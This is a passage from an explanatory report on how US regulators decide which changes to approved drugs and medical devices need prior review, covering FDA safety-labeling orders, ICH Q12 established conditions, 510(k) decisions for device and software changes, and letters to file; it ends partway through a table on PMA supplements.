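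FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) explains how the power works. It is a draft guidance, issued in September 2025 to replace a 2013 version, and FDA still listed it as a draft in June 2026. When FDA learns of new safety information, generally about a serious risk, it sends the company a letter with proposed wording. The company has 30 days to file a supplement or a rebuttal. If it accepts FDA's wording exactly, it may be able to use a CBE-0, but it should file a PAS if it wants different wording. If they disagree, FDA and the company can then discuss the change for up to 30 days, or longer if FDA extends the period. Within 15 days after the discussions end, FDA may order the change. The company then has 15 days to file a CBE-0, or 5 days to appeal.

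Even without an extension or an appeal, ordering a label change could take 90 days from the first letter. A company convinced by the same evidence could have changed the label on the day FDA received its supplement. The power to order changes is therefore a backstop for when companies fail to act, and FDA expects to use it rarely. Fines are capped at $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, which is little for a company with a widely sold drug. The more serious threat is that the company cannot lawfully ship the drug while it is in violation.

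FDA posts every order on its website, but it treats its initial letter about a single product as confidential. When FDA and the manufacturer settle, the public therefore sees the new label but not the argument that led to it.

FDA can require a label change for a generic drug under section 505(o)(4) only if the brand-name version is off the market. Otherwise, FDA usually settles the brand's label first and then notifies the generic makers, who should file a matching CBE-0 within 30 days. Since 2018 the section has also covered information about reduced effectiveness. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the drug industry group PhRMA asked FDA to clarify that it cannot use the section to narrow a drug's approved uses.

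### The harm a warning can do

The directional rule assumes that an unnecessary warning is a safer mistake than a missing one. FDA expressed doubts about this in its 2008 rule, arguing that overwarning may deter appropriate use of a drug or overshadow more important warnings. When FDA redesigned prescription labeling in 2006, it observed that labels had become longer, more detailed and more complex, which made them harder for health professionals to use. The 2008 rule cites no study of how often warnings deter patients from useful treatment, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

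The harm from adding a warning depends largely on what doctors and patients do after reading it. A stronger Phenergan label would have led clinicians to switch from IV push to an IV drip, which delivers the same drug with almost none of the danger. Patients warned about Fosamax have no such easy substitute. A patient frightened of a thighbone fracture might stop taking the drug and then break a hip because of untreated osteoporosis. If this happened to enough patients, the warning would cause more fractures than it prevented.

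It can also be hard to tell whether a change strengthens a label. In 1988, Wyeth proposed new wording about arterial injection. Levine's side presented it as a stronger warning, but the Vermont courts found that it was merely different. Merck's proposed reference to stress fractures added a warning, but it might have led doctors to expect a milder injury. An instruction to use a lower dose may reduce side effects but leave some patients undertreated.

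The evidence standard partly addresses this objection by keeping out purely speculative warnings. FDA can also reject a warning when it reviews the supplement, although it declined a commenter's request to explain its decision on every such supplement in writing. Neither safeguard helps much with a warning that looked justified at first but later proved groundless. The company needs a PAS to remove it, so labels tend to accumulate warnings.

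There is still a good reason to make removals wait. While FDA considers a new warning, patients may be suffering an injury that their doctors do not know to look for. Delaying a removal can also harm patients by keeping them from useful treatment, but they and their doctors keep the information they already had.

Warnings tend to reduce sales, so a company usually has more reason to play down a risk than to exaggerate it. FDA therefore reviews in advance the changes where the company's judgment is most likely to favor its own interests. Whether a change strengthens or weakens a warning is a rough guide to the risk to patients and a better guide to how far to trust the company proposing it.

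Lawsuits weaken this argument, because a company that fears losing in court may add doubtful warnings to protect itself. FDA's limit on unsubstantiated warnings is supposed to prevent that. But in the Supreme Court case *Levine*, neither Wyeth nor the federal government could point to a case in which FDA had acted against a company for strengthening a warning through a CBE-0.

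## Established conditions and what counts as a reportable change

Section 314.70 requires a company to report changes in the conditions established in its application, but it does not define which items count as conditions. An application can contain thousands of details, such as the speed of a mixer or the wavelength of light used in a laboratory test. Some of these details affect patient safety, while others only help a reviewer follow the process. Without an agreed list, a company that changes a small detail may file a supplement FDA did not need, or fail to file one FDA expected.

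This uncertainty may also have made applications less informative. Christopher Downey, a review chief at FDA, said in 2021 that he had seen submissions become less detailed over his almost ten years at the agency. He thought companies were afraid to include anything that might be burdensome to change later (Eglovitch, 2021, *FDA sees different tactics were successful in established conditions pilot*).

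ICH Q12 is an international guideline that lets a company and its regulator agree on the list of established conditions. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug industry groups write common technical standards, adopted it in November 2019. FDA issued it as US guidance in May 2021.

### Binding conditions and supportive information

*ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations for pharmaceutical product lifecycle* (2020), in the version published by the European Medicines Agency, defines established conditions as "legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality". Any change to an established condition requires a submission to the regulator. The rest of the manufacturing and quality information is supportive. The company provides it to show how it developed and makes the drug, and can change it without telling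 the regulator.

Companies in the United States do not have to propose a list of established conditions. If a company proposes none, its established conditions are those FDA would typically infer from the agency's regulations and guidance, according to FDA's *ICH Q12* (2021), a draft guidance on applying Q12 to American products. Q12 therefore lets companies negotiate the boundary for a particular product, or for a single manufacturing step while the others stay under the ordinary rules. A rule for revising AI safety frameworks would need a similar boundary between a developer's commitments and the explanation around them.

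### How an item gets onto the list

Q12 includes a decision tree for process parameters, which are settings such as temperature, speed and time. The company first asks whether a parameter could affect the drug's quality, using its own studies and its experience with other products. It considers how severe the harm could be and whether it has tested a wide enough range to cover the variation it expects in production. If the parameter affects quality, or if the company cannot reasonably exclude an effect, the parameter is an established condition, so a parameter that nobody has studied usually counts as one.

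The company then assesses how risky it would be to change each parameter on the list, given the other controls on the process, such as a later test that might catch a bad batch. This second assessment determines the reporting category. Downey emphasized that a critical parameter does not necessarily belong in the prior-approval category, because even a parameter that matters greatly to quality can be fairly safe to change if other controls would reveal a problem.

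Q12 has its own names for the categories, which FDA matches to its existing filings.

| Risk of the change | Q12 category | FDA filing |
|---|---|---|
| High | Prior approval | PAS |
| Moderate | Notification moderate | CBE-30 |
| Low | Notification low | CBE-0 or annual report |
| Lowest, outside the established conditions | Not reported | None; the company keeps a record |

The IQ Consortium, a drug industry group, asked FDA to adopt Q12's terms so that companies selling worldwide would have one vocabulary. Adopting them would blur the useful distinction between the CBE-0 and the annual report, because Q12's low category covers both.

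### One mixing speed under three approaches

The length of the list depends on how much the company knows about its process. FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Annexes* (2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical company that blends an active ingredient with three inactive powders before pressing tablets. If the blend is uneven, some tablets will contain too much of the drug and others too little. Blending speed is a critical parameter throughout the example, but the company's reporting obligations when it changes that speed vary.

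Under the minimal approach, the company has run the blender at 20 revolutions per minute for 20 minutes and has studied little else. Both settings are established conditions. The company has shown that its other checks would detect an uneven blend, so changing the speed carries moderate risk and requires a CBE-30.

Under the enhanced approach, the company has studied how speed and time together affect the blend. It registers a "design space" of 10 to 20 revolutions per minute (rpm) and 15 to 25 minutes, a region in which tests have shown that quality holds. It can slow the blender from 20 to 12 rpm without reporting the change, because both speeds are inside the region. Slowing it to 8 rpm would require a CBE-30. The company also no longer needs to register the routine test of the blend's evenness as an established condition, because its research has shown little risk of the powders separating.

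Under the performance-based approach, the company adds a near-infrared sensor that measures the blend while the machine runs and adjusts the settings in response. The blender typically runs at 15 revolutions per minute, but this is now supportive information, so the company can change it without a report. The sensor's method and the limit on unevenness become established conditions, and changing the method needs a PAS while changing the limit needs a CBE-30. FDA gives up control over the speed in exchange for control over the measurement that makes the speed less important.

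Companies can shorten the list of established conditions by doing research that resolves doubts about what affects the product. In the minimal version of the example, the company cannot rule out that moisture in the active ingredient affects how the powder flows, so a moisture limit of 1 percent is binding. In the enhanced version, it has tested moisture and found no effect within the range it explored, so the limit comes off the list. More research also reduces the filing required for changes to some remaining conditions. Widening the permitted range of particle sizes needs a PAS under the minimal approach but only a CBE-30 under the enhanced one. Tightening the range is a low-risk change under both, similar to FDA's lighter treatment of stronger warnings.

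Research can also show that a strict category is justified. In a second example from the annexes, a company grows cells that produce an antibody. The company finds that temperature has a low-to-moderate effect on one of the antibody's sugar chains, so temperature changes move from prior approval to a CBE-30. An ingredient or setting labelled "input Y" strongly affects the same sugar chain, so changing it still requires prior approval. The limit on microbial contamination stays in the strictest category under all three approaches, because contamination at that stage would be severe however well the company understood its process.

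These are teaching examples, and FDA warns companies not to use them as templates. They can be stricter than the ordinary rules. The blending example requires a CBE-30 for a mixing time outside the registered range, whereas FDA's 2014 list generally puts a change in mixing time for an ordinary tablet in the annual report. A company that copied the example could have to make a more demanding filing than if it had proposed no list.

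### The list, and who controls it

The product lifecycle management document is a table that sets out each established condition with the filing needed to change it. The sample in FDA's draft guidance uses the same blending step:

| Established condition | Filing for a change |
|---|---|
| Mixing by diffusion | PAS |
| V-shaped blender | Annual report, if the new equipment works on the same principle |
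| Batch size of 200 kg | Annual report for an increase of up to ten times; CBE-0 for a larger one |
| Speed of 10–20 revolutions per minute and time of 15–25 minutes | CBE-30 |

If the company does not specify a filing, FDA's ordinary rules apply. The document also gives the page of the application that justifies each condition, identifies the factories the conditions apply to, and lists any change protocols and promises of further work. In the annexes' version, the company promises to monitor how well tablets from 10 batches dissolve, because long mixing might over-lubricate the powder.

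The company drafts the list and proposes the categories, but neither takes effect until the regulator approves it. FDA expects the company to justify what it leaves out as well as what it includes. If the list includes three of the five parameters in a manufacturing step, the company must explain how it chose those three and why it left out the other two. It must describe how it assessed risk and supply the evidence, which may come from experiments, scientific knowledge or commercial production.

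The approved list is binding. A company must normally file a PAS and get FDA's consent before it loosens the list by removing a condition, widening one or moving one to a lighter reporting category, unless it uses a change protocol or commitment that FDA has already approved. It can make the list stricter immediately by filing a CBE-0 to add a condition that gives greater assurance of quality, provided it accepts the reporting category in FDA's regulations or guidance.

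The list also depends on the company's pharmaceutical quality system, the internal procedures it uses to control production and evaluate changes. FDA does not require a special inspection before a company can use Q12. But if an inspection raises doubts about how the company manages changes, FDA may need to modify the approved conditions or categories until the problem is fixed. When production moves to a new factory, the company has to reassess the conditions for that site rather than assume the old list still applies.

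### Why a short list still needs a full description

Q12 states that companies should describe the manufacturing process in as much detail as before, whichever approach they take, so they cannot omit supportive information from their applications. Otherwise, a reviewer might not know about a parameter and so could not ask why it is missing from the list of established conditions. In the blending example, the reviewer needs to know the usual speed and how the sensor controls it before agreeing that the speed is not an established condition.

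Using established conditions can increase paperwork, because a company that wants fewer binding details has to supply more evidence that leaving the others non-binding is harmless. FDA first described established conditions in a 2015 draft, partly in response to background information that cluttered applications. But Pink Sheet titled a 2019 article *Why ‘Established Conditions’ CMC Approach Could Generate More Supporting Information, Not Less*.

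FDA also asks for some information about changes outside the list. If a company revises a laboratory procedure without a submission, it should include a copy of the new version in its annual report. FDA typically does not review these copies unless it determines that the company has changed an established condition. The copies give the agency current versions of the tests and a chance to notice a mistake.

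### What happened in FDA's pilot

In February 2019, FDA announced an established conditions pilot program and planned to accept nine requests (Brennan, 2019, *CDER Plots Established Conditions Pilot*). It eventually accepted 10. By July 2021, it had approved six, two were pending, and companies had not yet submitted the other two, according to Eglovitch. The requests covered new drugs, generics and biologics, and included changes to products already on the market.

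Some companies proposed conditions without reporting categories, and others submitted schemes more complicated than any of Q12's examples. Downey said the conditions had to be detailed enough and that a company's assessment of what was critical should reflect the severity of the possible harm. AstraZeneca went through three rounds of questions and a teleconference, much of it about how its quality system would work. The company's head of regulatory affairs for manufacturing called the discussion "very productive".

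Lo Surdo, Cauchon and colleagues (2021), in *A Vision for ICH Q12*, described the pilot from the industry's side. The drug company GSK wanted to change the diameter of a column used to purify an antibody. It reviewed the 21 criteria registered for that step and scored each by the severity of its effect on quality. Criteria with middling scores stayed on the list unless data showed that they had no practical effect over a reasonable range. Seven remained as established conditions, and GSK classified the other 14 as items it could manage internally.

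Pfizer's list covered the entire quality section of its application for a tablet. Lo Surdo and colleagues compared the approved list with FDA's existing guidance and found 107 parameters for which changes would have needed a supplement but now needed no report. Of these, 65 were details of laboratory tests, and 18 were settings in the last step of making the active ingredient, where changes would otherwise have needed a PAS. FDA also let Pfizer file a CBE-30 instead of a PAS if it dropped a recrystallization step, which purifies the ingredient. Changing the basic principle of a laboratory test still required prior approval.

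These numbers show that Q12 can remove a lot of reporting for a company with good data. They do not show whether quality stayed the same or improved, since Lo Surdo and colleagues described the lists soon after the companies drew them up. The companies that volunteered were also large and well prepared.

### Guidance still in draft, and few users

FDA issued its draft implementation guidance in May 2021, using lessons from the pilot. FDA received 11 responses (Eglovitch, 2021, *Industry wants clarity on established conditions, PACMPs, reporting categories*). The trade group BIO asked whether companies should still consult the 2015 draft to find out what FDA "typically considers" an established condition. FDA has since removed the 2015 draft from its website, so companies that don't propose a list of established conditions must work them out from the regulations and several guidance documents.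 In April 2026, FDA still listed the implementation guidance as a draft that was "not for implementation", although Q12 itself and its annexes are final.

Few companies have chosen to define established conditions. *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles* (Nakayama, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the Japanese drug industry association's members, which include affiliates of foreign companies. Sixty companies responded. Between November 2019 and the survey in spring 2024, they defined established conditions in 5 of 85 new drug applications in the United States and 3 of 107 in the European Union. Seven companies also defined them in 19 filings for drugs already approved in the United States. Some of the survey's totals are inconsistent, but the discrepancies are too small to change the overall finding.

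Companies in the United States and Europe most often didn't define established conditions because nobody required it. Some did not understand the concept or saw no clear benefit, and some worried that an unfamiliar proposal would delay approval of a new drug, which explains why companies might prefer to try it first on a product they already sell. In Japan, 64 of 191 applications defined established conditions. Companies there were already used to something similar, because Japanese applications have had to mark the reporting category for future changes since 2005.

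Respondents also disagreed about when to choose the category. Of the 32 who answered this question for the United States, 14 preferred to decide when they were planning a change, while 10 preferred to decide during review of the application. Deciding during review makes later changes predictable, but the company has to judge a change before it knows the details. Q12 partly deals with this by telling companies to reconsider the agreed category when they make a change, especially if they are making others at the same time.

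### The European Union's narrower version

European law already had a detailed classification of "variations", the EU term for changes to an approved medicine. When EMA published Q12 in March 2020, the European Commission's *Note on EU implementation of ICH Q12* (2020) said that the risk-based method of choosing established conditions and their categories, and the lifecycle management document, were "not considered compatible" with that law. The EU could not recognize the document because its legislation did not mention it. Companies had to follow the existing classification because a technical guideline could not override the law.

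The EU has since amended its regulation, effective January 1, 2025, and issued new guidelines on variations, effective January 15, 2026, according to EMA's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*. The guidelines recognize the lifecycle management document, but only as an option. EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of Product Lifecycle Management (PLCM) document* (2026) states that the agency does not consider the document necessary for managing medicines in the EU, though it may help companies that sell in several regions. A company can't yet include the document in its first application and must submit it later as a Type II variation, the EU equivalent of a PAS.

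The EU version is also much less useful to the company, because it is more like a list of obligations than a negotiated agreement about them. If the document and the EU guidelines assign a change to different categories, the guidelines prevail. Changes to the binding parts of the file require a variation "whether or not addressed in the PLCM", so the company cannot leave an item out of the document and then change it without telling the regulator.

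Other regulators have also moved slowly. Nakayama and colleagues counted only three countries that had fully implemented Q12 by December 2024. Health Canada set a target of December 2025 for its initial implementation, which left out established conditions for all products. A company that negotiates a short list of established conditions with FDA may therefore still have to report changes outside that list to other regulators, which makes negotiating less valuable.

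### Can a company leave off inconvenient items?

The company has an interest in keeping the list of established conditions short, and it has most of the information. It runs the studies, scores the severity of each effect and writes the justification for each omission. Once FDA accepts that an item is supportive, the company may change it for years without reporting the changes. A reviewer who misses a weak justification may not see the item again until an inspection or a problem with the drug.

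FDA's main defense against a list of established conditions that is too short is its power to reject it. The company has to show that an effect on quality can reasonably be excluded, so FDA does not have to prove that an omitted item is dangerous. FDA also loses nothing by rejecting the proposal, because it can then apply its ordinary rules. When a company asks for a short list in a new drug application, another round of questions could delay sales, so it has some reason to leave out only the items whose omission it can defend.

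That defense is weaker after approval. Q12 expects companies to review their risk assessments periodically and update the list as they learn more. A company that discovers that an unlisted setting affects quality can add it with a CBE-0. But the company has to recognize the problem and volunteer for a new restriction. FDA can find the evidence during an inspection if it looks in the right records.

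It is hard to know how firmly FDA uses its power to refuse. Downey's account of the pilot, as Eglovitch reported it, covers the proposals and the lessons but not how many omitted items FDA put back on a list. GSK's reduction from 21 criteria to 7 could reflect excellent data, an overcautious original registration or a lenient assessment, and the numbers alone don't show which.

Still, FDA does not draw up its own complete list under the ordinary rules, and a company could avoid a future obligation by describing its process vaguely, as Downey suspected companies of doing. Under Q12, a company that wants to leave an item off the list has to disclose it and argue that it does not matter. This gives FDA a better chance of catching a bad omission, provided that reviewers insist on the full description and have time to read it.

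## When a modified device needs a new submission

A company that sells a cleared device measures every change against one provision, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), rather than an approved list of established conditions. The company must submit a new 510(k) before it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in the device's intended use. The regulation gives examples, such as a significant change in design, material or energy source, but does not define "significant".

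If a change crosses this threshold, the company may not sell the changed device until FDA clears it. Otherwise, the company writes a letter to file and goes ahead without telling FDA. Apart from one narrow exception for labeling, cleared devices have no equivalent of the CBE-30 or the annual report. The company makes the first decision about whether a change crosses the threshold.

FDA has been trying to clarify which device changes need a new submission almost since Congress created the device program in 1976. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (1997) explained that there were thousands of types of device and perhaps hundreds of possible changes, so a complete list of answers would fill volumes and soon be out of date. It used flowcharts instead. FDA's 2017 guidance of the same title replaced it but kept the basic format, and works through 32 numbered examples. The 2017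 guidance is not binding, and its answers are only that a new 510(k) is "likely" or "likely not" required.

### Changes intended to make a device safer

The company first considers why it is making the change. If it wants to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, such as by reducing a known risk or responding to injuries, FDA says it will likely need a new 510(k), regardless of the rest of the flowchart. A significant effect counts whether it is good or bad. In one of FDA's examples, a company thickens the wire in a biliary stent, a tube that holds a bile duct open, so that the stent is less likely to break. The company needs a new 510(k) because the wire's thickness is critical to how the stent performs.

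Drug companies, by contrast, can strengthen a warning or add a quality test without waiting for FDA's review. The difference has some justification, because a new warning doesn't alter the pill, whereas a redesigned stent might have new faults. But patients continue to receive the weaker stent while FDA reviews the stronger one. The rule also gives companies a reason to describe a safety improvement as routine engineering. FDA reduces this incentive by telling companies to assess the possible effects of every change, including those not intended to affect safety.

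A company generally doesn't need a new 510(k) if it only restores a recalled device to its specifications. It may need one if the correction alters the device.

### Labeling: wider use usually needs clearance

The company then works through every flowchart that applies, whether for labeling, technology or materials. FDA warns that labeling changes are often the hardest to assess, because subtle rewording can greatly affect how people use a device.

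FDA is most concerned about the indications for use, which describe the disease or condition the device is for and the patients who should receive it. Intended use is a broader term for the device's general purpose. Most substantive changes to the indications need a new 510(k), but a company can usually narrow the indications without one.

| Labeling change | Likely result | Opposite change | Likely result |
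|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use to reusable | New 510(k) | Reusable to single-use | Letter to file |
| Prescription to over-the-counter | New 510(k) | Over-the-counter to prescription | Letter to file |
| Add a new disease | New 510(k) | Drop one of three cleared indications | Letter to file |
| Delete a contraindication | New 510(k) before the change | Add a contraindication | New 510(k), but the label may change at once if the need is pressing |

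A device can perform differently and carry different risks when it is reused than when it is used only once. A company that restricts a reusable device to a single use does not usually need a new 510(k), because the risks of reuse already include those of a single use. A patient at home may need different directions than a doctor would to use the same device safely.

A new group of patients can be harder to recognize. The company compares the old and new groups by their demographics, diagnosis, prognosis, other illnesses and potential for complications. The change may also appear outside the indications statement. In FDA's example, a company's directions used to say to use the device when symptoms occur, and now say to use it once a day, even without symptoms. The device now serves healthy people as well as patients, so the company likely needs a new 510(k).

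For other labeling changes, the company considers who will use the device, where, how often and with what other equipment. Moving a device from the operating room to a hospital recovery room may make little difference, since both have trained staff, but moving it from hospital to home is more likely to need clearance. Plates and screws cleared for one long bone might be used on another without a new 510(k), but using them on the skull would probably require one.

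FDA normally wants to review any change in a device's contraindications, but as an exception to the usual wait, it does not intend to object if a company adds one immediately because of a pressing public health need. The company should notify existing users as quickly as possible and submit a new 510(k) marked "change being effected". This works much like a CBE-0 for a drug label. In 1997, FDA went further by urging companies to make such additions and letting them keep selling the device with the new label unless it told them otherwise.

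The device rule for ordinary warnings and precautions is less strict than the drug rule. FDA expects companies to monitor how people use their devices and revise the warnings promptly, generally without a new 510(k). In one example, the maker of a laboratory test learns that a newly approved drug may interfere with the results, so it adds this limitation to the labeling and keeps a record. But if the company deletes a known limitation, such as a statement that certain antibodies can cause false results, it needs a new 510(k).

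However, the question about intent also complicates warnings. FDA recognizes injury reports as a normal reason to revise a warning, but it treats a change made in response to injuries as likely to need a 510(k). In the example of the interfering drug, FDA notes that the company had received no reports of adverse events. A company that had received some might need clearance to add the same sentence, so the better-supported warning would take longer to reach users. FDA probably does not want that result, but the guidance does not resolve the conflict.

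### Technology and materials

In the technology branch, FDA usually expects a new 510(k) if the company changes the device's control mechanism, operating principle or energy type. Switching from mains power to a battery is an example, because it often makes a device portable and allows it to be used in new surroundings. Changes to packaging or expiry date rarely need a new 510(k) if the company supports them with a test method it described in an earlier one.

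Whether other design changes need a new 510(k) depends on how critical the altered feature is. Widening an endoscope's working channel by 1 millimeter is more likely to matter than lengthening the endoscope by the same amount. Existing evidence can also cover a new size. If FDA has cleared a family of biliary stents, and the company has shown that the narrowest and widest are the worst cases for safety and effectiveness, a new diameter between them likely needs only a letter to file. A stent 2 millimeters wider than the widest cleared one needs a new 510(k), because it might rupture the duct or be hard to place.

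For materials, the main concern is contact with the body. If a new plastic in a catheter raises a biocompatibility concern (how the body will react to it), the company can look for evidence in its own cleared or approved products. The formulation and processing must be the same, and the earlier product's contact with the body must have been at least as risky and as long. A plastic that the company has used safely in prolonged contact with blood can therefore go into a device that briefly touches skin, but not the other way around. A competitor's catheter generally doesn't count as evidence, because the company can't normally verify how it was made.

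The guidance has no separate branch for manufacturing changes. If a company switches from machining a metal part to stamping it, and this requires a different grade of steel and different dimensional tolerances, the company assesses the new steel and tolerances. If a new process leaves the labeling, technology and materials unaffected, the company doesn't need the flowcharts. Under drug rules, changes to the manufacturing process itself get more scrutiny.

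### Why passing the tests is not enough

Many of these questions lead to a risk-based assessment, in which the company considers how likely and how severe a harm would be. FDA says a new 510(k) is likely to be required if the change creates a new risk or significantly modifies an existing one. A risk may be significantly modified if its score changes, if it moves from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", or if the harm would last longer. The company can ignore hypothetical risks without scientific support, and risks that are negligible because they are both unlikely and minor.

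The company must consider effectiveness as well as injury. FDA gives the example of a radio-frequency device cleared for mild to moderate wrinkles around the eyes. Its maker wants to extend its use to severe wrinkles on the upper chest. The assessment reveals no new safety risk, but the treatment may be much less effective for that use, so the company needs a new 510(k).

If the assessment shows no significant effect, the company confirms this with the routine tests it used for the original design. A urinary catheter that is a few millimeters longer might pass them all, and the company can then write its letter to file. A monitor with a more sensitive circuit might give unexpected results on a simulator, in which case the company has to reconsider its decision.

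If the assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company must submit a 510(k) even if the device then passes every test. The regulation covers changes that "could" have such an effect, so passing the tests does not remove the requirement. As with drugs, tests chosen for the old version may miss a new kind of failure. If passing did remove the requirement, the company would also be the only judge of its own evidence in the cases where outside review matters most.

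FDA also tells companies to assess risk before counting any protective measures. In one example, customers complain that a device heats fluid too slowly, so the company installs a more powerful heater. The worst possible burn becomes more severe, and the risk before safeguards moves from "tolerable but undesirable" to "unacceptable". The company needs a new 510(k) even if a safeguard brings the final risk back into the acceptable range. Without one, patients would depend on the safeguard to control a more serious hazard than the one FDA reviewed.

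If a company must use a new test or new pass criteria because of a design change, FDA treats this as a sign that a 510(k) is likely required. Companies may still update their tests to follow advances in science or published standards.

A weakness of the assessment is that each company defines its own risk scores and categories. FDA acknowledges that the importance of a changed score depends heavily on how the manufacturer sets up the scale. A company with three broad categories will have fewer changes that cross a boundary than a company with ten narrow ones.

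### Software changes

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies the same legal threshold to software. The company asks up to four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only return the software to the specification of the last cleared device?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm?
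4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use?

Answering yes to the first or second question usually leads to a letter to file, while answering yes to the third or fourth usually leads to a new 510(k). A major rewrite of the code may need a 510(k) even if all four answers point to a letter to file, because it can affect performance indirectly.

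Two bugs that look the same to a user can get different answers to the second question. In two examples, a laboratory analyzer mistakenly merges new records with old ones. In the first, the cause is a coding error, and fixing it brings the software back to its specification, so the company documents the fix. In the second, the written requirement was wrong, so the company has to change the specification and goes on to the third question.

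Software also changes how a company estimates risk. Mechanical parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but a software fault tends to produce the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. FDA therefore tells companies to judge risk by severity alone if they cannot estimate the overall probability of harm.

Several examples concern alarms and safety limits. In one, a surgical robot stops moving if its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. If the company widens the permitted movement at the tip of the instrument to reduce false stops, it needs a new 510(k), even though it has analyzed the wider limit and found it safe. If it only improves the calculation, and the tip still stays within the cleared limit, it does not need one under the third question. Replacing an infusion pump's single blockage alarm with two more informative ones requires a new 510(k), because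 the alarm protects against significant harm. Adding a snooze button to a low-risk alarm on a dialysis machine normally requires only a letter.

For some software, FDA may agree to changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and the company can then make them without a new 510(k).

### How small changes add up

A company could avoid the threshold indefinitely by dividing a large change into small enough steps. Both 2017 guidances contain three rules that make this harder.

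In a hypothetical case, FDA clears a bedside monitor with an alarm that sounds 5 seconds after a patient's blood oxygen falls too low. The cleared specification allows a delay of up to 8 seconds. Nurses complain about false alarms, so the company adds one second to the delay with each software revision. Its assessment finds no significant effect on risk or performance for delays up to 8 seconds.

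| Version | Alarm delay | Compared with previous version | Compared with cleared device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared device | 5 seconds | – | – | – |
| Revision 1 | 6 seconds | +1 second | +1 second | Letter to file |
| Revision 2 | 7 seconds | +1 second | +2 seconds | Letter to file |
| Revision 3 | 8 seconds | +1 second | +3 seconds | Letter to file |
| Revision 4 | 9 seconds | +1 second | +4 seconds | New 510(k) |

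The company must compare each revision with the baseline, which is the device FDA last cleared, not with the previous version. Suppose the cleared device sounds an alarm five seconds after a patient's oxygen falls too low, and each revision adds one second to the delay. If the company compared each revision only with the one before, it would find a one-second change every time. After 20 revisions the delay would be 25 seconds, and the company might never have notified FDA.

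FDA's 1997 guidance required a new 510(k) when the "sum of the incremental changes" crossed the threshold. But in another passage, FDA confusingly told companies to compare a change with the last cleared device "collectively with" the version then on sale. The 2017 guidance consistently uses the last cleared device as the baseline.

The company must also assess simultaneous changes separately and together, even if each one looks harmless. Suppose revision 2 makes the alarm quieter as well as slower. A nurse might cope with either change alone, but the two together might leave too little time to respond.

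Finally, the next 510(k) should describe earlier changes that did not need one, if the original 510(k) would have covered the changed feature. When the company submits revision 4, it should list the three earlier increases in the delay. It would not need to list a new resistor on a circuit board, because a 510(k) doesn't normally describe such parts. If revision 4 also contains an unrelated improvement that doesn't need clearance, the company can release that improvement immediately, as long as the software works without the longer delay. In 1997, FDA wanted the 510(k) to incorporate all the planned changes.

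These rules do not cap the total drift. If FDA clears the 9-second delay, that becomes the new baseline, and the company compares a 10-second delay with 9 seconds instead of 5. But FDA has at least seen the accumulated change and could have refused it. Much also depends on the company's assessment. A low-oxygen alarm guards against serious harm, so a reviewer might think that even the first extra second could significantly affect the monitor's performance.

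### Letters to file

When a company decides against submitting a new 510(k), it has to explain why in a signed letter. According to FDA, the letter should describe the change and the reason for it, compare the modified device with the last cleared version, and give the analysis behind the decision. An FDA investigator should be able to follow the explanation, so highlighting a path on the flowchart or answering each question with "yes" or "no" is not enough.

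FDA provides a sample letter about a tube used in heart surgery. The supplier has stopped making the coated wire that guides the tube into place, so the company switches to an uncoated one. The letter notes that the tips of the old wire were already uncoated, that the steel comes from the same supplier, and that FDA cleared an earlier product with an uncoated wire. The company tests how the wire moves through the other parts and finds nothing unexpected. A much shorter letter is enough for a new company logo.

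The company does not send these letters to FDA. An investigator can ask to see them during an inspection, and some of the changes should appear in the next 510(k). But the company may not need another 510(k) for years, and until then FDA may not know that the device has changed or that the decision about the change was close.

Supportive information under Q12 raises a similar problem, but there FDA has agreed beforehand which items the company may change without a report. With a letter to file, the company decides alone each time whether a change needs a 510(k). FDA relies on the quality system regulation, which requires the company to review, test, approve and document design changes whether or not it files a 510(k). Since February 2026, the revised regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. A good quality system can catch many engineering mistakes, but it offers less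 protection against a company that consistently interprets "significantly" in its own favor. FDA has sometimes concluded during an inspection that a company with a letter on file should have submitted a 510(k).

### The 2011 draft that Congress ordered FDA to withdraw

In July 2011, FDA published a draft to replace the 1997 guidance. FDA presented it as an update, but device makers objected that they would have to submit many more 510(k)s for changes they had been documenting in their own files, and they feared this would delay routine improvements. FDA was concerned that old guidance and loose interpretation could let devices change substantially without review.

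In July 2012, Congress ordered FDA to withdraw the draft and barred the agency from using it in reviews or enforcement, under section 604 of the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act. The 1997 guidance stayed in effect, and FDA had to keep interpreting it as the agency had since 1997. Before issuing another draft, FDA had to report to Congress on what the disputed words in the regulation meant and how quality system requirements could reduce the need for premarket review.

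FDA published new drafts in August 2016 and final guidances in October 2017. It said it did not intend significant policy changes, and the 2017 text keeps much of the older logic, but some answers changed. In 1997, FDA did not require a 510(k) to add home-use instructions to a prescription device if home use was already accepted medical practice. In 2017, it said a move from professional to home use was more likely to need one. For implants, FDA became more lenient. The earlier guidance called for a new 510(k) whenever a company changed an implant material that touched tissue or body fluid. The later guidance allows a letter to file if the change raises no new biocompatibility concern or the company has suitable evidence from its own products.

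The dispute was hard to settle partly because the 510(k) system has so few options. When FDA decides that a type of drug change needs more than an annual report, it can require a CBE-0 or CBE-30, which still lets the company proceed before approval. For most changes to a cleared device, the only step above a private record is a full submission and a wait for clearance. An annual list of letters to file would have given FDA more information and cost companies much less than full submissions, though reviewers would have needed time to read it.

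### More filing options for the highest-risk devices

Devices with premarket approval (PMA) have a more graded system, under 21 CFR 814.39. FDA lists eight types of PMA submission, from a new application to a periodic report. The main types for changes to an approved device are:

| Filing | Typical change | When the company may sell the changed device |
|---|---|---|
| PMA supplement | New use, or a design change that affects safety or effectiveness | When FDA approves it |
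| Special PMA supplement, changes being effected | Stronger warning or extra inspection step | Once FDA acknowledges the supplement |
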